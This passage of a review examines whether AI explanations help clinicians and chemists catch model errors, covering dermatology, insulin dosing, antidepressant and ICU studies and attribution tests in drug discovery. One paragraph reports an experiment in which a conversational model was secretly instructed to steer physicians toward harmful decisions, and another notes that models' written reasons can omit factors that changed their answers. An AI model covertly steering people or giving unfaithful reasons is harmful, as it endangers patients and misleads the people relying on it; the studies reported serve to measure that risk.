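Whether the AI came first may have affected reliance. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when it did, though the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the group with written reasons. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and assistance, with about 19 in each, so this increase represents roughly four people.

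This evidence only weakly supports Columbia DBMI's statement that the order mattered almost as much as the user's expertise. Still, it takes little effort for doctors to write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In a version Zewe describes, the AI then suggests other conditions to consider, which the doctor could compare with their own diagnosis.

### Light and dark skin

Because skin models are often less accurate on dark skin, Xu and colleagues trained theirs to reduce this gap. For melanoma, ordinary training left a gap of 9.1 points between light and dark skin, and the method they chose reduced it to 2.1. They also selected photographs so that the AI would perform similarly on both skin tones.

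Without AI, lay people were 3.2 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin, and with AI the gap was 1.7 points. Among physicians, it fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. Neither reduction was statistically significant. The figures combine all four kinds of assistance, so they don't isolate the effect of explanations.

The selection of photographs matters most for the physicians. The AI they saw was right about 79% of the time, but in ordinary testing the model's accuracy across the four main diseases averaged 48%. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap in physicians' diagnoses, but one with 47% accuracy widened it. These accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that the model would make diagnosis fairer in an ordinary clinic.

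### Explanations that determine the diagnosis

Specialists are a better test of expertise because they can recognise melanoma fairly well without help. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) tested specialists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, and gave them a more faithful kind of explanation. The study's model looks for features that dermatologists already use and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two, so the features it lists are the basis of its diagnosis. As with Rudin's image networks, though, nobody can see how it detects each feature.

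The study's 116 clinicians averaged 66.2% accuracy alone, 72.3% with the prediction and 73.2% with both the prediction and the explanation. The last gain could easily be due to chance. But adding the explanation significantly raised their trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Babic and colleagues warn about this combination of greater trust and confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

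The clinicians agreed with 63% of the model's wrong predictions without an explanation and 67.9% with one. The increase wasn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 1.2-point decrease to a 10.9-point increase. Some clinicians would have made the same mistakes without the AI, so the 63% overstates how often it misled them. But the figure gives little reason to think that training in skin disease prevents doctors from being misled by a wrong prediction.

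A later version of the system did improve accuracy. In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so the gain is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

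The dermatologists always saw the images first with the prediction alone and then again with explanations. The second look could account for some of the improvement, though the team argues that doctors rarely remember such images. The system also showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier version had shown all of them.

To make this version more accurate, the team had added a separate output for the diagnosis. The listed features no longer determined the diagnosis, so the explanation was less certain to be faithful than in the 2023 study. The gain in accuracy in that earlier study was smaller and not significant.

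The team also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. With explanations on the screen, their gaze paused an average of 22.7 times when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 times when they agreed. They apparently examined disputed cases more closely with or without explanations. When the model was wrong, explanations made no significant difference to the number of pauses.

Clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from explanations in the 2023 study, but years of experience made no difference in the 2025 study.

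### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before and after showing them the AI's, which makes it possible to count the correct answers the doctors gave up. The 46 participants, all physicians in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

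Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The effect of CORA's advice depended heavily on whether the physician thought a citation supported it:

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

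When CORA was wrong, these specialists abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers. In 15 of those 17 cases, they thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

Paying attention to the citations was still sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physician raters found a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But the citations were misleading on the few questions where the evidence seemed to favour a wrong answer.

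The study doesn't establish that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because it didn't randomly assign them to see supportive or unsupportive citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. There were also few cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician was right. But the difference between 92% and 35% is large, so it is hard to argue that expertise alone is a dependable defence.

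*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more extreme effect. In this experiment, physicians made harmful decisions 49% of the time with a model secretly instructed to steer them toward harm, and 2% of the time with the same model instructed to steer them toward correct options. The 225 physicians were working in their own field, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. The manipulation was deliberate, so the 49% is not an estimate of how often ordinary AI errors mislead doctors.

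### Reasons from the model that made the diagnosis

GPT-4V had to justify another model's diagnosis. A language model that makes the diagnosis itself might seem able to explain it more faithfully. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the diagnosis because the answer depends partly on them, but a reason the model writes after its answer cannot affect it.

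A model's written explanation may omit a factor that affected its answer. In Ahsan and Wallace's experiment, the model's stated reasons never mentioned race, although a feature linked to race had changed its answers.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation, using medicine as an example. It points out that people often see only a summary of the steps, sometimes written by a smaller model. In that case, the reader has the same problem as Xu's participants, since one model is describing another's work. The paper accepts that intermediate steps can make answers more accurate, but aims to discourage people from asking models to give reasons to users.

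That recommendation seems too broad. If a model cites a laboratory result or a visible sign, a doctor can check whether it is there and whether it supports the diagnosis, even if the model didn't use it to reach that diagnosis. But reasons for a wrong diagnosis may pass the same check, as the mole's mismatched halves did.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure whether reasons help people detect wrong answers. A reader first judges an answer without the model's reasons, and then a reader judges it with them. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was correct. They then average the share of correct judgments with reasons across the groups:

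$$v = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, judged correctly}} + v_{\text{right, misjudged}} + v_{\text{wrong, judged correctly}} + v_{\text{wrong, misjudged}}\right)$$

The labels refer to the model's answer and the first judgment of it. A reader who accepts every answer scores 1 in the two groups where the model is right and 0 in the two where it is wrong, for an average of 0.5. This is no better than guessing, even if the model is right 90% of the time and the reader's ordinary accuracy is therefore 90%.

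Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, mostly with other language models as the readers. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores. In one smaller model, training on people's preferences between answers made errors harder to detect. Of the wrong arithmetic answers that readers accepted when shown no reasons, the share they caught when shown the model's reasons fell from 72% to 60%. The team suspects that this training makes the reasons for wrong answers more fluent and removes clues to the mistake.

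In a small study, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without reasons and 80.9% with them. None of these tests used medical questions, and a doctor may know more about a diagnosis than a student does about a competition problem. But the results don't support the hope that better models will automatically give reasons that help people catch errors.

Rewriting the reasons in a different style, or adding words to express the model's confidence, didn't reliably help either, but adding new information did. For mathematics questions, the researchers added a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same question, which could reveal inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of outside fact-checking.

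A skin diagnosis tool could similarly use GPT-4V as a second model. Developers could ask it to diagnose the photograph independently, instead of giving it the first model's diagnosis and asking for reasons, and warn the user if the two models disagreed. Whether the warning helped would depend on how accurate GPT-4V was and how often both models made the same mistake. Developers could measure this on photographs with known diagnoses before showing the tool to patients.

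## Explanations for insulin doses and other prescriptions

GPT-4V's reasons for a skin diagnosis were plausible partly because the researchers had told it which diagnosis to justify. Developers can also make a computed explanation more plausible by building medical knowledge into the software that produces it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this for a black-box model that recommends insulin doses. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai began using the model, with explanations, in December 2022.

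### How the software explains a dose

Too little insulin leaves a patient's blood glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that recommends insulin doses, developed from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. One part of the model forecasts how a patient's glucose will change. Another part uses these forecasts to learn, by trial and error on simulated patients, which doses keep glucose in a healthy range. The developers also trained the model to stay close to the doses clinicians had prescribed, and its recommendations differed from those doses by an average of 1.1 units.

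The software by He and colleagues explains a recommendation by making many altered copies of the patient's record, running the dosing model on each copy and fitting a weighted sum to the resulting doses. SHAP can be calculated in much the same way, but the sum in this software also includes a share for each pair of inputs, calculated with the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index.

In the invented model of death risk, for example, SHAP split the points that appeared only when old age and low blood pressure occurred together. The newer index lists them separately as a joint effect, which is the forecast with both factors, minus the forecast with each one alone, plus the forecast with neither:

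$$40 - 20 - 16 + 10 = 14$$

It would therefore distinguish this model from the additive one, which had the same SHAP values but has a joint effect of zero. This is an advantage for insulin, because a high glucose reading means something different after a small dose than after a large one.

Some of the explanations still looked wrong to doctors. He and colleagues cite European data law as one reason to explain the model at all, and they worried that explanations contradicting medical knowledge would confuse and mislead clinicians. Three specialists therefore reviewed the explanations and worked with the engineers to turn clinical guidelines into constraints, repeating the process until the specialists were satisfied.

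In simplified form, with the usual squared error, the software looks for the shares $\alpha$ that minimise this sum:

$$\sum_{m} w_m\bigl(\langle \alpha, x_m\rangle - y_m\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{k}\lambda_k\, C_k(\alpha)$$

Here $x_m$ is an altered copy of the record, $y_m$ is the dose the model recommends for it, and $w_m$ is that copy's weight. The first part grows as the explanation matches the model less closely. The second part grows when the explanation breaks a medical rule $C_k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that rule counts.

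One rule requires that a rise in glucose increase the dose and a fall reduce it. Another favours glucose readings taken while the relevant insulin is active. Others cover changes in other diabetes drugs, the joint effects of glucose and insulin, and the weight given to missing records.

### A corrected explanation of an unchanged dose

The rules apply only to $\alpha$. The doses $y_m$ come from the finished dosing model, which the procedure does not retrain. He and colleagues write that one constraint "refined the model's accuracy", but this can only refer to the explanation, since the patient would be offered the same dose with or without the constraints.

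In an example from He and colleagues, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut the day before from 6 units to 3, and the glucose reading after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. A doctor would probably conclude that 3 units was too little. In the original explanation, however, the joint effect of the smaller dose and the higher glucose lowered the new recommended dose. They call this wrong, and after they added the constraint, the joint effect raised it.

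But the original explanation might have been right about the model. Suppose an invented dosing model behaves like this:

| Yesterday's lunch | Dose recommended today |
|---|---|
| 6 units, glucose steady | 6.0 units |
| 3 units, glucose steady | 4.0 units |
| 6 units, glucose higher | 7.5 units |
| 3 units, glucose higher | 4.5 units |

Higher glucose adds 1.5 units to the recommended dose if yesterday's dose was 6 units, but only 0.5 if it was 3. This is a fault, because a rise in glucose after a dose cut is a strong sign that the patient needs more insulin. A faithful explanation would show that glucose and yesterday's dose have a joint effect of 4.5 − 4.0 − 7.5 + 6.0, or −1.0 unit, which could alert a doctor. A constraint on the explanation could make that number positive, and the software would then move the difference to other inputs or accept a worse fit. The recommendation would still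 be 4.5 units, but the doctor would no longer see the warning.

The negative sign may also have been a mistake in the explanation. The software estimates a very large number of shares from a sample of altered records, and many of the inputs are closely related. If the sign was a mistake, the constraint may have made the explanation more faithful. Rerunning the dosing model on versions of this patient's record, as in the table, would help show which is true. He and colleagues don't report doing this, and their main article gives no figure for how closely the constrained explanations match the model's behaviour.

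Two other constraints could hide faults in the same way. One stops the explanation from emphasising missing records, but models sometimes rely on missing data. An explanation that played down missing values would have made the filled-in measurements in Chang and colleagues' intensive-care data harder to notice.

The rule about relevant glucose readings raised the proportion of such readings in the explanations from 30.9% to 65.4% for patients from Zhongshan, and from 26.0% to 43.5% for patients from two other hospitals. Before any constraints were applied, SHAP and Integrated Gradients had both given surprisingly little weight to glucose for some types of insulin. He and colleagues took this as a weakness of those methods, but the fact that two different methods gave the same odd result is also a reason to suspect the dosing model. A separate test, which shuffled inputs to see how much the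 model depended on them, confirmed that past insulin doses were influential, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the right glucose readings.

### Agreement with experts

Specialists reviewed 40 cases to see whether the constraints had improved the explanations, without knowing which version they were reading. For each dose, they picked the three factors they thought should matter most. The software's ten highest-ranked factors included 58.6% of the specialists' choices before the constraints and 80.6% afterwards. The share of listed factors the specialists judged correct in kind, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

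The specialists based these judgments on medical guidance, so the scores measure plausibility and can't show whether the explanations are faithful. The scores were also almost certain to rise somewhat after the team added rules to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) criticises the common practices of judging explanations by how convincing people find them and designing methods to do well on that measure.

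Agreement with experts can be useful if the explanation is not altered. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan compare a model's explanations with people's to assess the model's reasoning. Under this approach, the original 58.6% agreement would have been a reason to examine the dosing model, especially in the cases where agreement was lowest.

Doctors want an explanation partly to check whether the model is medically sensible, but this method assumes that it is. The best defence of the constraints is that the model learned partly by copying clinicians, so medical knowledge is a reasonable guide to how it works. When several explanations fit the model's outputs about equally well, the most medically sensible one might usually be right. If the developers are confident in a rule, they could instead build it into the dosing model, which would change the dose as well as the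 explanation. Rudin suggests doing this for models whose output must rise with a certain input.

### Eight clinicians and a set of scrambled explanations

He and colleagues tested the explanations on four junior and four more experienced clinicians, who chose doses for the same 40 cases three times. The error is how far, on average, the clinicians' doses were from those that a panel of three specialists recommended.

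| Help available | Dose error, in units | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The error fell significantly from 1.14 to 0.89 units overall, but neither step was statistically significant on its own. He and colleagues conclude that the dose alone "contributed little" and that explanations may be indispensable in some situations. But the dose reduced the error by 0.13 units and the explanation by another 0.12, so their results don't support this contrast.

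Even the second reduction may not be due to the explanation. Everyone worked without AI in the first round, saw the AI's dose in the second, and saw the explanation in the third. At least a week passed between rounds, but by the third the clinicians had already worked through every case twice. He and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order could have had a minor effect. With only eight clinicians, one or two unusual people could also change the averages noticeably.

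Accuracy improved significantly among the junior clinicians but not the experienced ones, whose confidence still rose significantly when they saw the explanations. We would expect this if the explanations gave them what Babic and colleagues call ersatz understanding, though practice could also have made them more confident.

In a further test with 10 cases, the team kept the AI's doses but scrambled the explanations, matching factors with the wrong effects. Specialists checked that none of the scrambled explanations happened to make medical sense, and the clinicians weren't told about the change. The explanations then helped the clinicians less or made them do worse, especially the junior doctors.

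He and colleagues see this as evidence that explanations need to be medically reasonable. It does suggest that the clinicians read the explanations and weren't just reassured by having them. But the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, and a doctor who loses confidence after reading nonsense is behaving sensibly. The team also paired the scrambled explanations only with the model's ordinary doses. The constraints create the opposite risk, that a sensible explanation will accompany a bad dose, which the team didn't test. Junior doctors might be persuaded to accept such a dose if implausible explanations can turn them away from a good one.

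### Testing the doses on patients

He and colleagues also suggest that doctors may be unwilling to accept advice from a black box. Trials from the same group of hospitals provide little evidence of this. In Wang and colleagues' first trial, with 16 patients, physicians adopted 90.2% of the model's recommendations. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial in which physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations from an insulin-dosing system. The paper doesn't mention any explanations for the recommendations.

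Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to insulin doses from the AI, which physicians reviewed each morning, or to doses from senior specialists. Over five days, sensors recorded glucose in the target range 76.4% of the time in the AI group and 73.6% in the specialists' group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better for the AI, so it met the team's criterion of being no more than 6 points worse. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, an October 2026 review, covers this and other randomised trials of insulin software.

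Such trials provide the evidence a hospital most needs, because they measure how the doses affect patients. An average over 149 people could still hide a fault that affects only a few, such as those whose glucose rises after a cut in insulin. The hospital could check its records to see whether those patients' glucose stayed high after they received the recommended dose.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

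*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations paired with bad recommendations, which the insulin study did not do. The task was choosing an antidepressant, which suits this test because doctors have little to guide them. According to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, they mostly choose by trial and error, and only about 42% to 53% of patients respond.

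The 220 participants, mostly psychiatrists, all worked in the United States. Each chose drugs in 17 short cases about invented patients, five without AI and 12 with a recommendation that the researchers had made up. A third of the recommendations were bad, such as venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had caused heart disease. Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and participants got the score of the drug they chose.

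Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had a placebo, a sentence saying only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Others listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, and the rest gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score, good advice | Average score, bad advice |
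|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without AI, the average score was 0.357. Good advice raised it to 0.384 overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while bad advice lowered it significantly, to 0.299. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, but they averaged only 0.356 with the AI's help, so on the whole they relied on it too little.

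Clinicians scored lowest when bad advice came with facts from the patient's history. They scored significantly lower than without AI, but not significantly lower than with bad advice and no explanation. So this kind of explanation didn't protect clinicians, but there is only weak evidence that it made things worse. Clinicians given bad advice scored highest when it came with prescribing rules, perhaps because the rules included reasons to avoid a drug, but this difference could also be due to chance.

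Participants didn't seem to notice when they were doing worse. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 without AI, 3.65 with good advice and 3.62 with bad advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. But participants with greater familiarity tended to have lower scores and higher confidence.

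Like the insulin study, this one used specialists' ratings instead of patient outcomes, so nobody knows how well real patients would have done on these drugs.

### Fluids and blood pressure drugs in intensive care

Patients with sepsis often need fluid through a drip and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the best amounts are uncertain and specialists can't agree on a reference dose. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much AI advice changed doctors' doses, without judging whether the new doses were better.

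Eighty-six intensive-care doctors reviewed cases taken from real records. For each case, a doctor saw the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with an explanation. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. Its explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average, so it showed why the patient belonged in the group but not why the dose suited that group.

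Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation chose fluid doses that differed by 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw only the data. When an explanation came with the recommendation, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour. For the vasopressor, the difference was the same with or without the explanation. Adding an explanation did not measurably increase the AI's influence, and doctors who rated the explanations as more useful were no more likely to follow the advice that came with them.

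Several doctors commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma here, because an AI may be valuable precisely when it finds patterns that doctors don't recognise, but an explanation based on such patterns is unlikely to persuade them. The constraints described by He and colleagues would make the explanation more persuasive by hiding the unfamiliar pattern, whether it was a discovery or a mistake.

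The same group later tested how physicians respond to dangerous AI advice in a more realistic setting. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

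Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, so the experiment can't show how physicians would have done without them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the physicians looked, as recorded by eye-tracking cameras. Their gaze rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, and almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They didn't clearly pay more attention to the explanations in unsafe cases, though the study was too small to rule out a difference.

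The physicians seem to have recognised the danger from the doses, which were extremely high or low. Looking at the dose probably wouldn't reveal a fault like the one in the insulin example, where the dose might be wrong by only a unit or two.

### Learning from patients who recover

Doctors might still discover a faulty model by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had rated sensitivity to a new drug as high for half the patients and low for the other half. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered.

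The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, participants rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug})$$

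| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels affected which evidence the physicians saw. With the useless drug, a typical participant treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and saw about 16 of them recover. About five of the seven untreated patients also recovered, but a participant who didn't notice this could think the drug worked. The physicians rated the working drug's effect on the low-sensitivity group almost correctly, but still left 44% of that group untreated.

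The artificial setting may have encouraged the physicians to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease and had no other information about the patients, and Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on the label could be reasonable under those conditions. The effect may also have little to do with AI, because the team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public who weren't told that the labels came from an AI. Some physicians would probably have thought a useless drug was effective even without labels, since most patients recovered anyway.

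The experiments cast doubt on the idea that doctors will correct a faulty model once they see enough results. A hospital would do better to compare outcomes systematically than to rely on its doctors' impressions. But nobody in these experiments saw an explanation, so the results don't show whether one would have helped the physicians question the labels or made the labels more convincing. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments and giving some of the physicians a plausible reason for each label.

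## Explanations in the search for new drugs

Unlike the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, chemists looking for new drugs can check a model directly by making or buying a molecule and testing it. They can therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis.

### Colouring the atoms

A model may forecast whether a molecule will bind to a target (usually a protein involved in a disease), kill a bacterium or poison human cells. Laboratories can test thousands of molecules, but suppliers' catalogues list millions, so researchers use forecasts to choose which to test, a practice chemists call virtual screening.

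Many of these models are graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. A feature attribution method scores each atom's contribution to the forecast, and software colours the atoms in a drawing of the molecule according to their scores. Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and colleagues did this for forecasts of whether a molecule would block hERG, a channel in heart cells. Drugs that block hERG can cause dangerous heart rhythms, so a chemist might try to replace the atoms highlighted as contributing to a forecast of blocking.

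Other models take as input a molecule's fingerprint, a list of the small fragments it contains, and explanations of these models assign credit for the forecast to those fragments. *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* describes a variant that finds which fragments activate each unit inside a toxicity model, then assigns the unit's credit to those fragments.

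### Perfect forecasts and the wrong atoms

For most real drugs, nobody knows exactly which atoms are responsible for binding. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues therefore invented 16 binding rules, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine", so that the correct answers would be known. They used each rule to label molecules from a public database as binding or not, and balanced the data so that every combination of the chemical groups in a rule was equally common. Then they trained two kinds of graph network on the data for each rule.

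They coloured the atoms using Integrated Gradients, with a blank molecule as the baseline, and scored the result with an "attribution AUC". When a rule requires certain groups, this is the chance that a random atom in those groups gets more credit than a random atom elsewhere in the molecule. The table shows one network's figures for four rules. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018).

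| A molecule binds if it contains | Model AUC | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene (two joined carbon rings) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluorine and a carbonyl group | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| A primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Fluorine, an unbranched carbon chain, and either a primary amine or no alcohol | 0.999 | 0.67 |

Either the attribution method was at fault, or the networks had learned something other than the rule. McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules to find out which. For one molecule that satisfied the third rule, the network predicted a 0.97 probability of binding, but the attribution method gave some of the credit to ring atoms that were irrelevant to the rule. The team changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its predicted probability of binding fell to 0.20. They found at least one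 such failure for every rule whose attribution AUC wasn't high.

The fault came from the data. The database holds only some of the possible molecules, and certain fragments tend to occur together in those molecules. Balancing the groups named in the rule had left other patterns that a network could use instead. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) reports that simple models, logistic regression and random forests, also had very high AUCs on invented rules even though their predictions were attributed to the wrong atoms.

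McCloskey and colleagues then applied the idea to real drug data for ADRB2, a protein that many asthma drugs act on. They took one hypothesis about what makes a molecule bind, a benzene ring linked by two carbons to a charged nitrogen, and relabelled the molecules as if it were true. The network had a perfect AUC of 1.0, but its attribution AUC was only 0.11. The colours consistently marked only the charged nitrogen. A small change that made one molecule break the rule lowered its score only from 0.999 to 0.995.

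A chemist who saw only the colours might have been satisfied, because the charged nitrogen was part of the rule. The test shows that a network trained on these molecules could miss the rule even if the rule were true and the measurements had no errors. It doesn't show whether the hypothesis about ADRB2 is true.

McCloskey and colleagues also describe a way to look for such failures without attributions. They added or removed up to two atoms or bonds in nearly every chemically valid way, which made a test set about 5,000 times as large as the original. This is easy when a computer can label each new molecule by applying the rule. For a real protein, every new label would need a laboratory measurement, so a clue about which atoms to change is much more useful.

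### Taking the protein away

Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, used a simpler test and found a larger fault. DUD-E, the collection that supplied the ADRB2 data, covers 102 target proteins, with 22,886 molecules known to be active against them and over a million decoys. The decoys were chosen to resemble the active molecules in properties such as weight but not in structure. Chen and colleagues trained networks on three-dimensional pictures of each molecule in its target protein, and the average AUC was 0.98.

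They then replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and retrained the networks. The average AUC was still 0.98, and the AUC for a typical protein changed by only 0.001. Removing the protein from the test data of the original networks also made almost no difference, so those networks had hardly used it.

Active molecules for the same protein often resemble each other, and the way DUD-E's makers chose decoys made the decoys recognisable. To measure these two effects, Chen and colleagues took networks trained only on molecules and tested them on other proteins. They also replaced the usual decoys with drugs that act on other proteins.

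| Network trained on molecules for | AUC, usual decoys | AUC, other proteins' drugs as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The same protein | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| A protein with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| A protein with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

In the bottom right cell, neither kind of resemblance can help, and the networks perform no better than chance. The 0.927 result is still useful to someone looking for close relatives of known drugs, but not to someone looking for a drug against a new protein.

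Chen and colleagues' test is the more decisive of the two. If the forecasts stay the same without the protein, the model isn't using it, and nobody has to judge whether a coloured atom makes chemical sense. The team had also looked inside one network and seen that its first layer gave the protein little weight. Later layers could have changed this, so they compared the network's scores with and without the protein. McCloskey and colleagues also got their proof by rerunning the model on altered molecules. They used the attributions to choose which atoms to alter, which they couldn't have done by removing a whole input.

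Passing Chen and colleagues' test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model whose accuracy drops without the protein might only be identifying the protein and predicting from what usually binds to it. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* argues that "affirmative proof" that a model has learned physical interactions can come only from observing which parts of the input it uses. But a model could also use the right atoms because it has memorised similar drugs.

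A harder test keeps the protein but disrupts the pocket where the drug binds. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, ran this test on AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, which predict the joint structure of a protein and a drug. In one protein, they replaced every amino acid that touched the bound molecule with glycine, the smallest amino acid. All four models still put the molecule in the same place. When they filled the pocket with bulky amino acids instead, two models left the molecule entirely inside it, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. In a set of 285 protein–drug pairs, AlphaFold 3 kept the drug in place in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. The expected results were based on physical principles, not measurements of the altered proteins, so some drugs might still have bound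 weakly, although overlapping atoms are physically impossible.

The older problem also persists. *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning*, a 2022 review, repeats others' advice to train models on only the drug or only the protein as a check. *MIRAGE* (2026) made that comparison and again found that these models performed as well as models given both.

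Another common check is to scramble the measured outcomes and retrain the model. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for 5-HT2A Receptor Binding Affinity*, models trained on scrambled outcomes scored below 50% on new molecules, while those trained on the real outcomes did well. This rules out coincidences, but it wouldn't have caught the fault in DUD-E. Scrambling breaks the link between the outcomes and any shortcut, as well as their link to the real chemistry, so a model that relies on the shortcut still passes.

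### Networks with a known rule inside

McCloskey and colleagues knew the rule behind their labels but not what their networks had learned. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty by setting the weights of 14 graph networks by hand. Each network detects one chemical pattern, and none made a mistake when tested on millions of real molecules, so if an attribution method highlights the wrong atoms, the error must come from the method.

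The team built each network with two versions of its final step, and both versions gave correct answers. With one version, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule containing the pattern for 11 of the 14 networks. It did so for only one network with the other version. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two popular methods designed for graph networks, mostly did no better than chance.

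Even with the better version, Integrated Gradients sometimes failed. In one molecule, a carbon atom that had no effect on the answer got more credit than some atoms in the pattern. The method fades the molecule in from blank and adds up each atom's influence along the way. This carbon had an influence only while the molecule was partly faded in. For another pattern, the ranking was imperfect about 15% of the time. So without the altered molecules, a low attribution AUC wouldn't have been enough to show that McCloskey and colleagues' networks were at fault.

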